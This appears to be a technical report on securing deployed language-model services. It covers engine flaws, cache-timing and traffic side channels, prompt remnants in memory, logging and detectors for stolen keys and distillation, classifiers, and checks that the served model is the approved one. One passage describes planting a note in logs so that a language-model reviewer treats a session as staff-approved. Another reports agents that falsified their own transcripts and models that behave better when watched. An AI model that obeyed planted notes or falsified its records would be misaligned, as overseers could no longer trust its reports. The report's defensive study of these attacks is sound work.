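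OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), updated in October, marks the vulnerability as disputed and says that the proposed patch did not fix it. It quotes a third party who suggests a harmless cause, which is that the engine groups requests into batches of different shapes, and this can change the order of the GPU's calculations and therefore the rounding. In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-7141 Detail* recommended a patch and listed the severity as only 2.9.

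The stable result with an ordinary request counts against this explanation, though that request may have produced a different batch shape. However, the wrong answers stayed exactly the same when the researchers replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text, which fits the explanation well. Repeating the experiment with vLLM's setting that makes results independent of the batch would help settle the dispute. The user gets a wrong answer in either case, but leftover data would mean the engine had failed to keep requests separate.

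A different vLLM flaw could send a user part or all of another user's result from the same batch, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-73558 Detail*. The cause was an integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. Version 0.27.0 fixed the flaw.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* describes a similar leak that starts with a malicious GGUF file. If the file contained an oversized table of weights, vLLM filled only part of the memory set aside for it. Leftover data from other users' requests could then enter the model's calculations without causing an error. A company that accepts only GGUF or safetensors files therefore still needs to check the sizes declared inside them.

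### How response times reveal other users' prompts

Some leaks don't require a bug. Before a model writes its first token, it processes the prompt and stores intermediate results for each token. In most language models, each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts start with the same text, the engine can reuse the results for the shared part without changing the answer.

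If users share a prefix cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and measure the time to the first token. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent the same text. An engine that processes *r* tokens per second saves about *n*/*r* seconds on a cached prefix of *n* tokens, so at 10,000 tokens per second, a 1,000-token prefix saves about 100 milliseconds.

The attacker can try to extend a correct guess piece by piece, but 20 more tokens would save only 2 milliseconds at this speed, and network delays can easily hide that difference. Repeating a guess and averaging the times may not help either, because the first attempt may put the text in the cache. The method works best for long prompts with few plausible versions, such as a standard form in which only the name is unknown, if enough text follows the name.

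The difference can be much larger on slower machines. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 cached and 50 uncached requests for each of four models on llama.cpp. With one Qwen model, the first token took 47 milliseconds when the prefix was cached and 1,150 when it was not. The two groups of times did not overlap for any model, even over a real internet connection. In simulations, they remained fully distinguishable when the random network delay had a standard deviation of up to 100 milliseconds, but began to overlap at 500.

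### The audit of commercial providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They needed to know whether a provider cached prompts and, if so, who shared the cache:

1. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, sometimes several times, to get it into the cache.
2. Another account sent a prompt that began with the same 95% of the letters, and the researchers timed the first token.
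3. For comparison, they timed new random prompts, which were almost certain not to be in the cache.
4. They collected 250 times of each kind and tested whether the two sets came from the same distribution, using a very strict threshold (*p* < 10⁻⁸).

Researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all users. OpenAI did this for an embedding model, but its GPT-4o mini chat model shared a cache only within each organization. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations or updating their documentation.

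The audit showed that the leak existed, but the researchers did not recover any real customer's prompt. Single measurements were less reliable than the overall result. The researchers tried to pick out cached requests using response times measured on their own computers, and average precision ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across the shared caches, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The results date from 2024 and do not show what providers do now. A company can run the same test on its own service with two accounts, and should repeat it after each engine update.

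### The cost of separate caches

Giving each customer a separate cache stops customers from detecting each other's cached prompts, but the engine must then process shared text again for each customer. If a service puts the same 1,000 tokens of instructions before every prompt and receives 50 first-time customers per second, separate caches add 50,000 tokens of work per second, enough to occupy five engines that each process 10,000 tokens per second.

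Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this overhead. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) proposes adding a secret value for each customer to the labels of cached text, so that one customer's request can't match another's entries. Adding it only where prompts start to differ would preserve an estimated 93% of the cache's benefit. Addagada measured the leak on a real vLLM server but tested the defence only in simulation. The operator would also have to mark correctly where private text begins. Its own standard instructions are safe to share, but a customer's document should stay private even if another customer sends the same one.

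*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) proposes isolating only selected prefixes. *Mirage* (2026) argues that the system must still fully reprocess those prefixes for ordinary users. It keeps the prefixes in a shared cache and disguises response times only after it detects a pattern of probing, so its protection depends on recognizing the attack. *Isonomy* (2026) aims to isolate every request at nearly the speed of full sharing in systems with several engines. Until operators have more experience with these methods, sharing only the company's own instructions is a sensible compromise, with fully separate caches for customers who send very sensitive text.

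### What encrypted answers reveal

Someone who watches a user's internet connection may be able to infer the topic of a conversation without decrypting it. Encryption hides the text but not its length, because each encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. When a service streams its answer, the observer sees a sequence of message sizes and delays that depends on the words.

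In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognize one topic, the legality of money laundering, from this traffic. They tested 28 models, using 100 versions of a question on the topic and up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. In that setting, for 17 of the models, the best classifier found 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

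The data cannot support this projection. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.026%. That would mean about 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations, compared with at most 0.2 correct alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. The leak is still serious for someone already under suspicion, because the observer has far fewer conversations to search.

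McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding, sending several tokens at once, and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none prevented it. Padding and extra packets use more bandwidth, while grouping tokens delays the text. A service could hide the sequence completely by sending each answer in one piece, although its total length would still be visible. At 50 tokens per second, a user would then wait ten seconds to see any of a 500-token answer. The observer only listens, so the attack will not appear in the provider's logs. The provider has to record its own test traffic and check what an observer could infer from the sizes.

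### Prompts left in memory and logs

Running a model on one's own machine avoids sending prompts to a provider, but the serving software may keep copies of them. Ibrahim and colleagues put random identifiers in prompts and then searched the software's memory, where they found 13 or 14 copies of each prompt. In a test where 12 users took turns on one server, the researchers could recover prompts from 11 of the users afterwards.

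The software copied the text at several stages and released memory without erasing it. The researchers changed it to clear some of these copies, including the cache. This reduced the recovered text from about 10.8 MB to 3.35 MB, which still included prompts from 11 users. Clearing the cache changed response times by less than 0.6%, so the main difficulty is finding every copy.

To read the engine's memory, an attacker needs a program running under the same user account as the engine. Some copies of prompts also reach the disk. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, logged prompts by default in the version tested, but turning off one setting stopped this. The researchers found no prompts in the engine memory they examined after the server had shut down, so restarting the engine between sensitive users may help, although the model must then be loaded again.

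### Isolation, updates and signs of failure

Giving a customer a separate engine protects against several of these problems, because that customer no longer shares batches, caches or a scheduler with other customers. The main drawback is idle hardware. Three customers who are each busy for a third of the day, at different times, could share one GPU, but with separate engines they would need three. Most companies will probably reserve separate engines for their most sensitive customers and use cheaper controls for the rest.

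Every control should have a test or measurement that shows when it has stopped working:

| Control | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Keys required on every route | a test request without a key gets an answer |
| Ownership checks on saved data | one test account can open another's conversation |
| Private network for workers | an outside scan can reach a worker, or an unknown machine connects to one |
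| Limits on outgoing connections | the engine contacts the metadata service or an unexpected internal address |
| Separate caches | a timing test with two accounts finds a difference |
| Limits on each customer's use | one customer's requests make others wait much longer |
| Prompt updates | a running engine is older than the version that fixes a known flaw |

An operator can run most of these tests automatically every day. The tests should run against the live service, because a route or port that was closed in testing may be open in production.

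Updates need particular attention because attackers may act within hours of an advisory. The flaws described so far were all disclosed in 2026, and a company running vLLM could have needed versions 0.14.1, 0.22.0, 0.26.0 and 0.27.0 to fix them, depending on the features it used. OSV also lists *CVE-2026-9540* (2026), a denial-of-service flaw in version 0.19.0 with a public exploit. Each update can change the engine's speed or the model's answers, so the company has to repeat at least part of the release gate.

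Attackers may exploit a flaw before the company has finished testing the update that fixes it. The company should therefore prepare a way to turn off risky features immediately, such as image links, video input or user-supplied embeddings. For operators who cannot update LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests removing image links from requests before they reach the engine, or disabling image models altogether. Customers lose a feature for a few days, but the company has time to test the new version properly.

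## Logging and alarms in live model services

A company can patch its serving engine promptly and still not notice that a stranger is using it with a stolen key. To notice, it needs records of what the service did and alarms that pick out the few records worth a person's time. There is little agreed guidance on either. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, collected what practitioners find difficult. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and they reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring:

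- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: is the service consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and is its output good?
- security: does it withstand attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

The result is a catalogue of expert opinion, so it does not show how common or costly each problem is. The only barrier it lists specifically under security is detecting deceptive behaviour, since a model that detects monitoring may behave better than it otherwise would. It lists the difficulty of collecting logs from many machines under operations, but this affects security staff too. The difficulties common to every category are a lack of shared standards for what to measure, a shortage of qualified staff, and no clear plan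 for what to do after an alarm. OpenAI's staff faced the last of these in June 2026, when they confirmed that an alert was real and let the test continue.

### Records to keep at each layer

| Layer | Records | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Host and network | programs started, outgoing connections, large transfers, GPU use | an engine running an attacker's commands, or possible theft of weights |
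| Identity | account, key, payment method, network address, registration date | a stolen key, or many accounts with one owner |
| Model version | hashes of the weights, template and configuration, and the engine's version | answers from a model that nobody approved |
| Request shape | time, tokens in and out, gap since the last request, wait for the first token | flooding, automated use or a stuck engine |
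| Content | prompt, answer, classifier scores, refusals | harmful requests, or one template repeated by many accounts |
| Tool calls | tool, arguments, result, and the person whose permissions the agent used | an agent going beyond its user's rights |

An investigator usually needs logs from several layers. If someone steals a key, the identity logs may show that it was used from a new network, the request logs may show a burst of traffic, and the tool logs may show which databases the thief reached. To connect these logs, the gateway can give each request a random identifier that every later component copies into its own log. Each component should also record which step called it, because the clocks on two machines can differ by more than the time between two steps, so timestamps can put the steps in the wrong order.

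Some agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests falsified their own transcripts, so host and network records, which the model cannot edit, are the best check on deceptive behaviour.

### Stolen accounts and keys

A thief with a valid key passes the server's key check, so an alarm has to rely on how the thief uses the key. There may be very little time. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, cites decoy servers run by the company Pillar Security, which recorded about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days. Attackers first used an exposed credential after nine minutes. A detector that runs once a day would be far too slow, but one that runs every few minutes could work as follows:

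1. For each key, it collects the network, the client software, the model requested, the number of requests and the spending.
2. It compares each of these with the key's own history, or with similar customers if the key is new.
3. For each unusual observation, it estimates a ratio *r*, which is how many times more common the observation is with stolen keys than in normal use.
4. It multiplies the ratios by the odds of theft before any evidence:

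odds of theft = prior odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × …

Suppose one key in 10,000 is stolen at any time. A request from a new network might be 30 times more common with stolen keys, and a request for a model the customer has never used ten times more common. Together they raise the probability of theft to about 3%, which is high enough to warn the owner but far too low to cut off a paying customer. If traffic also jumps to ten times its normal level, which might be 100 times more common with stolen keys, the probability rises to 75%. The service could then pause the key until the owner confirms the activity.

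Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent, but they often are not. A customer who moves to another cloud provider may change network, model and volume on the same day. The operator should therefore run the detector on past migrations before letting it pause keys automatically.

### Model extraction

Model extraction also consists of valid requests, so alarms for break-ins will not detect it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July 2026, tried to extract model reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. They did this by manipulating their interactions with the model, not by breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

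Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts telling Gemini to reason in the user's language. Google thinks the aim was to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English, and says its systems recognised the attack in real time. These counts come from the companies' own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. If the counts are accurate, campaigns differ in size by a factor of more than 100, and an alarm set for MiniMax's volume would miss a campaign the size of DeepSeek's.

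A detector for extraction should judge groups of accounts:

1. It links accounts that share payment methods, networks or devices, or that send requests in step with each other.
2. It measures how often the group repeats a template, how narrowly it concentrates on valuable abilities such as coding, and how often it asks the model to write out its reasoning.
3. It compares the group's use with what its subscriptions would normally produce.
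4. It combines these measurements into a score and sends the highest-scoring groups to investigators, with a threshold low enough to keep them fully occupied.
5. Depending on the investigators' confidence, the service limits the group's requests, shows it less of the model's reasoning or closes the accounts.

The third step follows a September 2026 joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI on Chinese extraction campaigns. The advisory also recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

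Single accounts are hard to judge because extraction resembles heavy but honest use. Lee simulated both kinds of customer, with these typical values:

| Measurement | Extraction account | Honest heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 4 | 5 |
| Requests per session | 33 | 25 |
| Share of use through the programming interface | 95% | 25% |
| Average gap between requests | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
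| Variation in the gap (standard deviation) | 8 seconds | 45 seconds |
| New subject matter covered (score) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Query volume hardly separates attackers from legitimate users. Regular timing is a better signal, but an attacker can easily disguise it with random delays. Breadth is harder to disguise in this simulation because the attacker wants to cover a whole field of knowledge. The campaigns that Anthropic reported instead concentrated on a few abilities, mainly coding and tool use. Lee notes that this kind of extraction leaves a very different pattern, with long chains of tool calls and little variety in the queries. A company needs to test its detector on both kinds of extraction.

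The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect extraction, so that a copy trained on them learns less. Google says some of its defences can degrade a model trained on Gemini's answers. If the suspicion is wrong, however, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing it. Extraction operators may well notice the change, since the advisory says they have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures. An open refusal is usually better, because a customer refused by mistake can complain.

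Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says these data are tokens of Claude's reasoning. A company can count only the extraction it detects, so the measured amount would also fall if some operators switched to methods that Anthropic does not recognise.

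Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false positive rate below 0.1% and says that Anthropic may charge for legitimate requests it blocks by mistake. If the rate applies to individual requests, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. At that scale, refunds and a quick way to appeal matter to customers as much as the false positive rate.

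### Attacks spread over many accounts

Per-account limits work poorly against an attacker with thousands of accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. Lee's simulated heavy user makes about 125 requests a day, so a limit strict enough to stop this campaign would also have stopped many honest customers.

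Anthropic later reported heavier use. According to the US radio station WDEZ, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. This period overlaps with that of the earlier count, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice. At the peak, the accounts averaged roughly 850 requests a day each, and an ordinary limit could have caught many of them. Limits remain useful because they force the attacker to obtain and maintain more accounts.

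Accounts seem easy to replace, though. Anthropic describes resellers whose networks spread requests over its own service and several cloud platforms, and open a new account whenever Anthropic bans one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers.

Averaging activity across a group of accounts can reveal an attack that is not visible in any single account. Suppose ordinary accounts send an average of 20 coding requests a day, with a standard deviation of 40, and each of an attacker's accounts sends 40. Each of the attacker's accounts is only half a standard deviation above average, which is unremarkable. But the average over 400 ordinary accounts has a standard deviation of only 40/√400 = 2, so a group of 400 that averages 40 is ten standard deviations above the ordinary average.

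This works only if the company links the right accounts. Attackers can buy separate network addresses and payment cards, and split their requests among providers so that no company sees the whole campaign. The three agencies therefore recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records. The company may also link unrelated accounts, because hundreds of students at one university may share a network and an assignment, so it should investigate linked accounts before banning any of them.

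Repeated templates are also becoming a less reliable clue. WDEZ reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the answers. Because customers wrote these prompts, they vary as much as ordinary ones.

### Classifiers on prompts and answers

Other detectors look for harmful requests, whoever sends them. A classifier reads the prompt, the answer or both, and scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the service refuses to answer or stops partway through.

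Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, which helps it recognise harmful answers. When human testers attacked the system, this classifier cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) by more than half. But it increased computing costs by 50%, which few services could accept for every request.

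Anthropic therefore put a cheap classifier in front of it. The cheap one screens every exchange and passes on only those it flags. If the first classifier adds a cost *c*₁, flags a share *q* of exchanges, and the second adds *c*₂ for each exchange it reads, the average added cost is

*c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂.

With illustrative values of 2% for *c*₁, 5% for *q* and 50% for *c*₂, the total is 4.5%. False refusals also fall, because both classifiers have to make the same mistake. If the first wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly refuses 1% of those, the service refuses 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

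Using two classifiers in sequence also lowers the detection rate, because an attacker who fools the first never reaches the second. If each catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it reads, together they catch only about 90%. The first classifier should therefore have a low threshold for flagging, which is acceptable because its flags do not by themselves cause refusals. Anthropic has also developed classifiers that reuse calculations the model has already made while writing its answer, which further reduces the computation needed for screening.

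One flagged prompt is weak evidence about the person who wrote it. It may be a researcher's test, a badly worded question or an attacker's first attempt. A company learns more by recording refusals for each account and looking for repeated ones, especially if the user keeps rewording the same request.

### Resource abuse

Some attackers want to use a service's computing time or deny it to others. Lee's detector covers this and seven other kinds of attack. Its inputs include the number of requests and tokens, the time between requests, the number of simultaneous sessions, and totals for the past seven days. A set of decision trees turns these into nine probabilities, one for honest use and one for each kind of attack. In Lee's sample records, a flooding session contained 382 requests about half a second apart, while an honest one contained six requests about 23 seconds apart.

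Choosing the most probable of the nine possibilities works tolerably for flooding but fails for quieter attacks, because about 98% of traffic is honest and "honest" is nearly always the most probable answer. Lee's best overall rule accepts a session as honest only if the probability of that is at least 95%. Otherwise, it divides each attack's probability by that attack's threshold and chooses the attack with the largest result. For example, a session might be 90% likely to be honest, 6% likely to be extraction and 4% likely to be flooding. With thresholds of 2% for extraction and 4% for flooding, the results are 3 and 1, so the detector reports extraction.

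Lee measured the rules by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are right. The new rule raised F1 for extraction from 0.00 to 0.65 and for jailbreaks from 0.01 to 0.83, but lowered it for flooding from 0.62 to 0.51 and for stolen keys from 0.45 to 0.34. A company should therefore probably use different rules for different attacks. No rule scored above 0.04 for misuse of agents.

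The response to an alarm can start with a temporary limit, because slowing a customer for an hour does much less harm than closing the account. The limit should apply to processing time as well as the number of requests, because in the GRIEF tests one valid request at a time was enough to stall vLLM.

### Late and mistaken labels

Lee simulated all of the traffic because no public collection of labelled attacks exists and providers have good reasons not to publish one. The detector relies on signals that Lee built into the simulation, so its accuracy on real traffic would probably be lower. Lee's result on how a company measures that accuracy is more useful.

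Lee graded the same detector against two sets of labels. One was the truth, which a simulator knows. The other imitated what a security team would have, with missed attacks, wrongly suspended customers and verdicts that arrive months late. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest sessions, the results were:

| Labels used for grading | Attacks caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 99% | 77% |
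| A security team's labels | 38% | 36% |

A team that trusted its own labels might discard an excellent detector. The team can better estimate how well the detector works by running harmless test attacks from its own accounts, since it knows the correct label for each. Checking random sessions that raised no alarm is also worthwhile but slow. If one in 1,000 contains a missed attack, an analyst has to read about 1,000 sessions to find one.

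In the test, 77% of the detector's alarms were correct, but that figure depends on attacks making up 3.2% of sessions. If only one session in 1,000 were an attack, 9% of the alarms would be correct.

### Drift caused by users and by attackers

Live traffic changes, and a detector trained on last year's requests may make more mistakes on this year's. This is called drift. A common way to measure it is to divide requests into categories and calculate

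*D* = sum over the categories of (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*),

where *q* is a category's old share of traffic and *p* its new share. If coding requests rise from 30% to 40% of traffic and everything else falls from 70% to 60%, *D* is about 0.04. If nothing changes, it is zero. The same value could result from a new group of customers or from an extraction campaign, so the operator needs other evidence to find the cause.

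The first suspect should be the company's own software. Staff can run a fixed set of old requests through the detector again. If the scores have changed, a recent update is the likely cause. If they have not, the traffic is different, and several clues help to explain why:

| Evidence | Changing users | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts involved | old and new customers of many kinds | mostly new accounts, or accounts with shared details |
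| Timing | follows a holiday, a product launch or the news | many accounts change in step |
| Prompts | varied wording | small variations on a template |
| After a limit on some accounts | those customers slow down, complain or pay for more | the traffic moves to other accounts |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the timing of the switch alone would not have distinguished the operators from those customers.

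The last row of the table is the most informative because the company can test it by limiting a random half of the suspicious accounts and checking whether the other half becomes busier. Honest customers have no reason to take over each other's work, but the three agencies describe extraction operators who switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A patient attacker could avoid detection by not shifting work to the other accounts, but would lose half of the traffic.

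Staff should not retrain the detector on the new traffic until they know the cause, because an attacker may be sending that traffic to train the detector to ignore an attack.

### Attacks on the monitoring system

A full set of logs is an attractive target because it collects in one place what thousands of people typed in private. Some of them may never have heard of the company that holds the logs. If the allegation about Moonshot and DeepSeek is true, their customers' conversations, some with sensitive information, passed through Claude without those customers dealing with Anthropic. Log storage therefore needs encryption, narrow permissions, and its own record of who searched for what. The programs that write logs need permission to add entries but not to read or delete them.

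Attackers can also get at the data before it reaches the log. According to Lee, the group behind the March 2026 compromise of the LiteLLM gateway put the same password-stealing program into Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. A compromised gateway can read every prompt and leave its own activity out of the record. Comparing independent request counts may expose this. If the gateway logs 10,000 requests but the engine and the provider's bill both show 10,400, someone is probably sending 400 requests that the gateway does not log.

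Many companies have too many logs for people to read, so they ask a language model to review them. An attacker can exploit this by putting a prompt for the reviewer in the logged text, such as a note claiming that staff have already approved the session. This can work because language models don't reliably separate the text they are judging from the instructions they should follow. The three agencies report an attempt at this kind of deception, in which MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product. A log that contains no deception can also bias the reviewer. METR found that the model it used to read the July transcripts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review.

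The reviewing model should therefore have no tools and no power to close an alarm. It can raise a session's priority or summarise the session for an analyst, but alarms based on counts, network connections and permissions should go to staff whatever the model concludes. The company can test the model by regularly inserting fake attacks that contain such notes. If the model stops flagging them, staff should stop relying on its summaries.

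### Full logs and users' privacy

The argument for keeping all logs is that nobody knows in advance which records an investigation will need. An extraction campaign can look like ordinary work until an analyst compares prompts from months apart. Deleting text also makes it harder to establish what a stolen key exposed, or to explain to a customer why they were wrongly banned.

The case against storing the text is that most of it belongs to people who have done nothing wrong, and a breach of the logs could hurt them more than the attack the logs were meant to detect. Removing names does not solve this. Rao and colleagues cite research on chatbot conversations in which tools for finding personal information mostly missed sensitive material in sexually explicit stories. They also cite a warning that times and details of activity can identify a person even when the account identifier reveals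 nothing.

Retention limits reduce the harm from a breach, but a short limit can delete evidence that a slow investigation needs. Lee's simulation assumes that a team ever confirms only 10% of extraction sessions, with a median delay of 90 days. With Lee's distribution of delays, a company that deleted prompts after 30 days would lose the text before about 99% of these confirmations, compared with 8% if it deleted them after 180 days. Lee chose the delays by hand, so these percentages are only a guide, and each company should calculate its own from past cases.

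A better compromise is to keep measurements of each request for longer than its text. As each request arrives, the service can calculate the measurements its detectors need, such as length, timing, subject and a fingerprint of the template, and keep them for a year. It can delete the prompts after about 30 days unless they belong to an open investigation. In Lee's detector, the strongest signals were the number of requests, the range of subjects, and the devices and networks that accounts shared, none of which requires storing the full text. The measurements are still personal data, however, and if a new detector needs different ones, the service cannot calculate them from deleted prompts.

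Aggregated analysis lets staff see only patterns that many accounts share. Anthropic's tool Clio works this way, and its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. For example, a minimum of 50 accounts per pattern would still reveal a campaign that uses thousands of accounts, but it would hide one person planning an attack. Detecting that person requires automatic classifiers, with a rule that an analyst may open the conversation only after an alarm and must record the reason.

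NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings by Rao and colleagues, includes how often to run monitoring checks among its open questions. The right frequency probably differs for each detector. Checks for stolen keys have to run within minutes, while a weekly comparison of linked accounts may be enough to find a slow extraction campaign. A company can therefore restrict most staff to recent measurements and give a few investigators access to older records.

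## Checking that the running model is the approved one

A server can log the hash of the approved weights with every request and still give customers answers from something else. A signed manifest protects the stored files, but after loading them, a provider may still quantize the model to save memory, send some requests to a cheaper model, or use the wrong sampling settings. An intruder may also alter the answers.

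Honest mistakes can do as much damage. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The serving software kept excluding the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies hosting Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The tests compared how each host's model called tools with how a reference copy did, and some hosts scored only 61–72% for similarity.

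### What hardware attestation measures

Hardware attestation gives a customer signed evidence of what software a machine started. It requires a processor with a trusted execution environment, which encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the machine's owner. For a virtual machine, it works as follows:

1. At launch, the processor hashes the virtual machine's initial memory.
2. It signs the hash and its own configuration with a key bound to the chip.
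3. The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer.
4. It compares the hash with the expected one.

The GPU produces its own report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), the report from NVIDIA's H100 contains 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, which the customer's software compares with reference values from NVIDIA.

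These reports do not cover weights that the server loads later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes an open-source server that hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The customer can trust this hash after verifying the code that calculated it. Like a signature, the hash does not show how the model behaves, but if it matches the one from a company's own release gate, the company already has test results for that file.

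The launch measurement also does not cover later events, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the approved serving engine can take over the program without changing the measurement. Linux can log the hashes of files opened after launch, but an attack that stays in memory might not open any. The evidence should also cover the chat template and sampling settings, since either can change the model's answers.

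Attestation is also vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that in the TEE.fail attack, the attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and also compromises the operating system's kernel. Imamura says the equipment costs under $1,000 and can extract the signing keys, which lets the attacker forge reports. Attestation is therefore weakest when the company under suspicion owns the machine, and Imamura recommends a neutral host for the most sensitive checks.

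Speed is a smaller obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. But customers can use attestation only if the provider offers it, and many can only send prompts and read answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Such customers can collect answers from the endpoint and from a trusted copy, then test whether both sets come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It depends on a kernel *k*, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Theirs counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The squared distance is

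MMD = average *k*(*p*, *p*′) + average *k*(*q*, *q*′) − 2 × average *k*(*p*, *q*),

where *p* and *p*′ are separate answers from the trusted copy, and *q* and *q*′ are separate answers from the endpoint. Suppose a prompt has a one-word answer. The trusted copy says "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the endpoint says each half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.58, two from the endpoint with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.08. If the distributions were the same, it would be zero.

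Even samples from identical models differ by chance, so the test needs a threshold. One way to set it is to shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating the MMD each time. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the result counts as a difference, with a false positive rate of about 5%. Another way to test for a difference is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

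This kernel misses some differences because it compares one position at a time. If one model answers "red car" or "blue van" equally often, and another answers "red van" or "blue car" equally often, the MMD is zero. A kernel that counts only identical answers would detect the difference, but long answers are rarely identical, so it would need far more samples. Such a kernel is more practical when the answers come from a short list of options, and *AgentProv* (2026) uses a kernel of this kind to compare agents' choices of tools.

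### Results on commercial endpoints

Gao and colleagues tested the method on models that they had quantized or watermarked themselves. They used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. The median power, or share of altered models detected, was 77.4%. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When they compared different models, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family. For example, it detected the swap of Llama 3.1 8B for the 70B version 75% of the time.

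They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Llama models in summer 2024, accepting either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as genuine. Each test cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's, one of which was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

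A failure does not prove fraud. A misapplied sampling setting also changes the output distribution, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between the output distributions of copies of the same model on different serving software. A pass is weak evidence too. The paper reports that for smaller models, the same kind of test detected quantization less than 20% of the time and usually about 5%, which is what chance would produce at a 5% false positive rate.

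Providers can make detection harder by substituting only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers an endpoint that uses a cheaper model for a share *ρ* of requests. Its output distribution moves only a fraction *ρ* of the way towards the cheaper model's, so the squared MMD is *ρ*² times what it would be if every answer were substituted. At 10%, it is a hundredth as large, and the customer needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. A test that would have cost $1 then costs about $100, which a business customer can still afford.

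### Token probabilities and shared seeds

A customer with the model's weights can get more information from each answer. The simplest method is to run the answer through a trusted copy and compute the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p* over the answer's tokens, where *p* is the probability the copy gave each token. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead ranks the endpoint's answer among answers from a local reference model. If both models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

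Both methods check whether answers are plausible in aggregate, which leaves a dishonest provider some room to alter the model. Karvonen and colleagues quantized a model and then adjusted its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, until its average cross-entropy matched the original's. Detection by cross-entropy then fell almost to chance.

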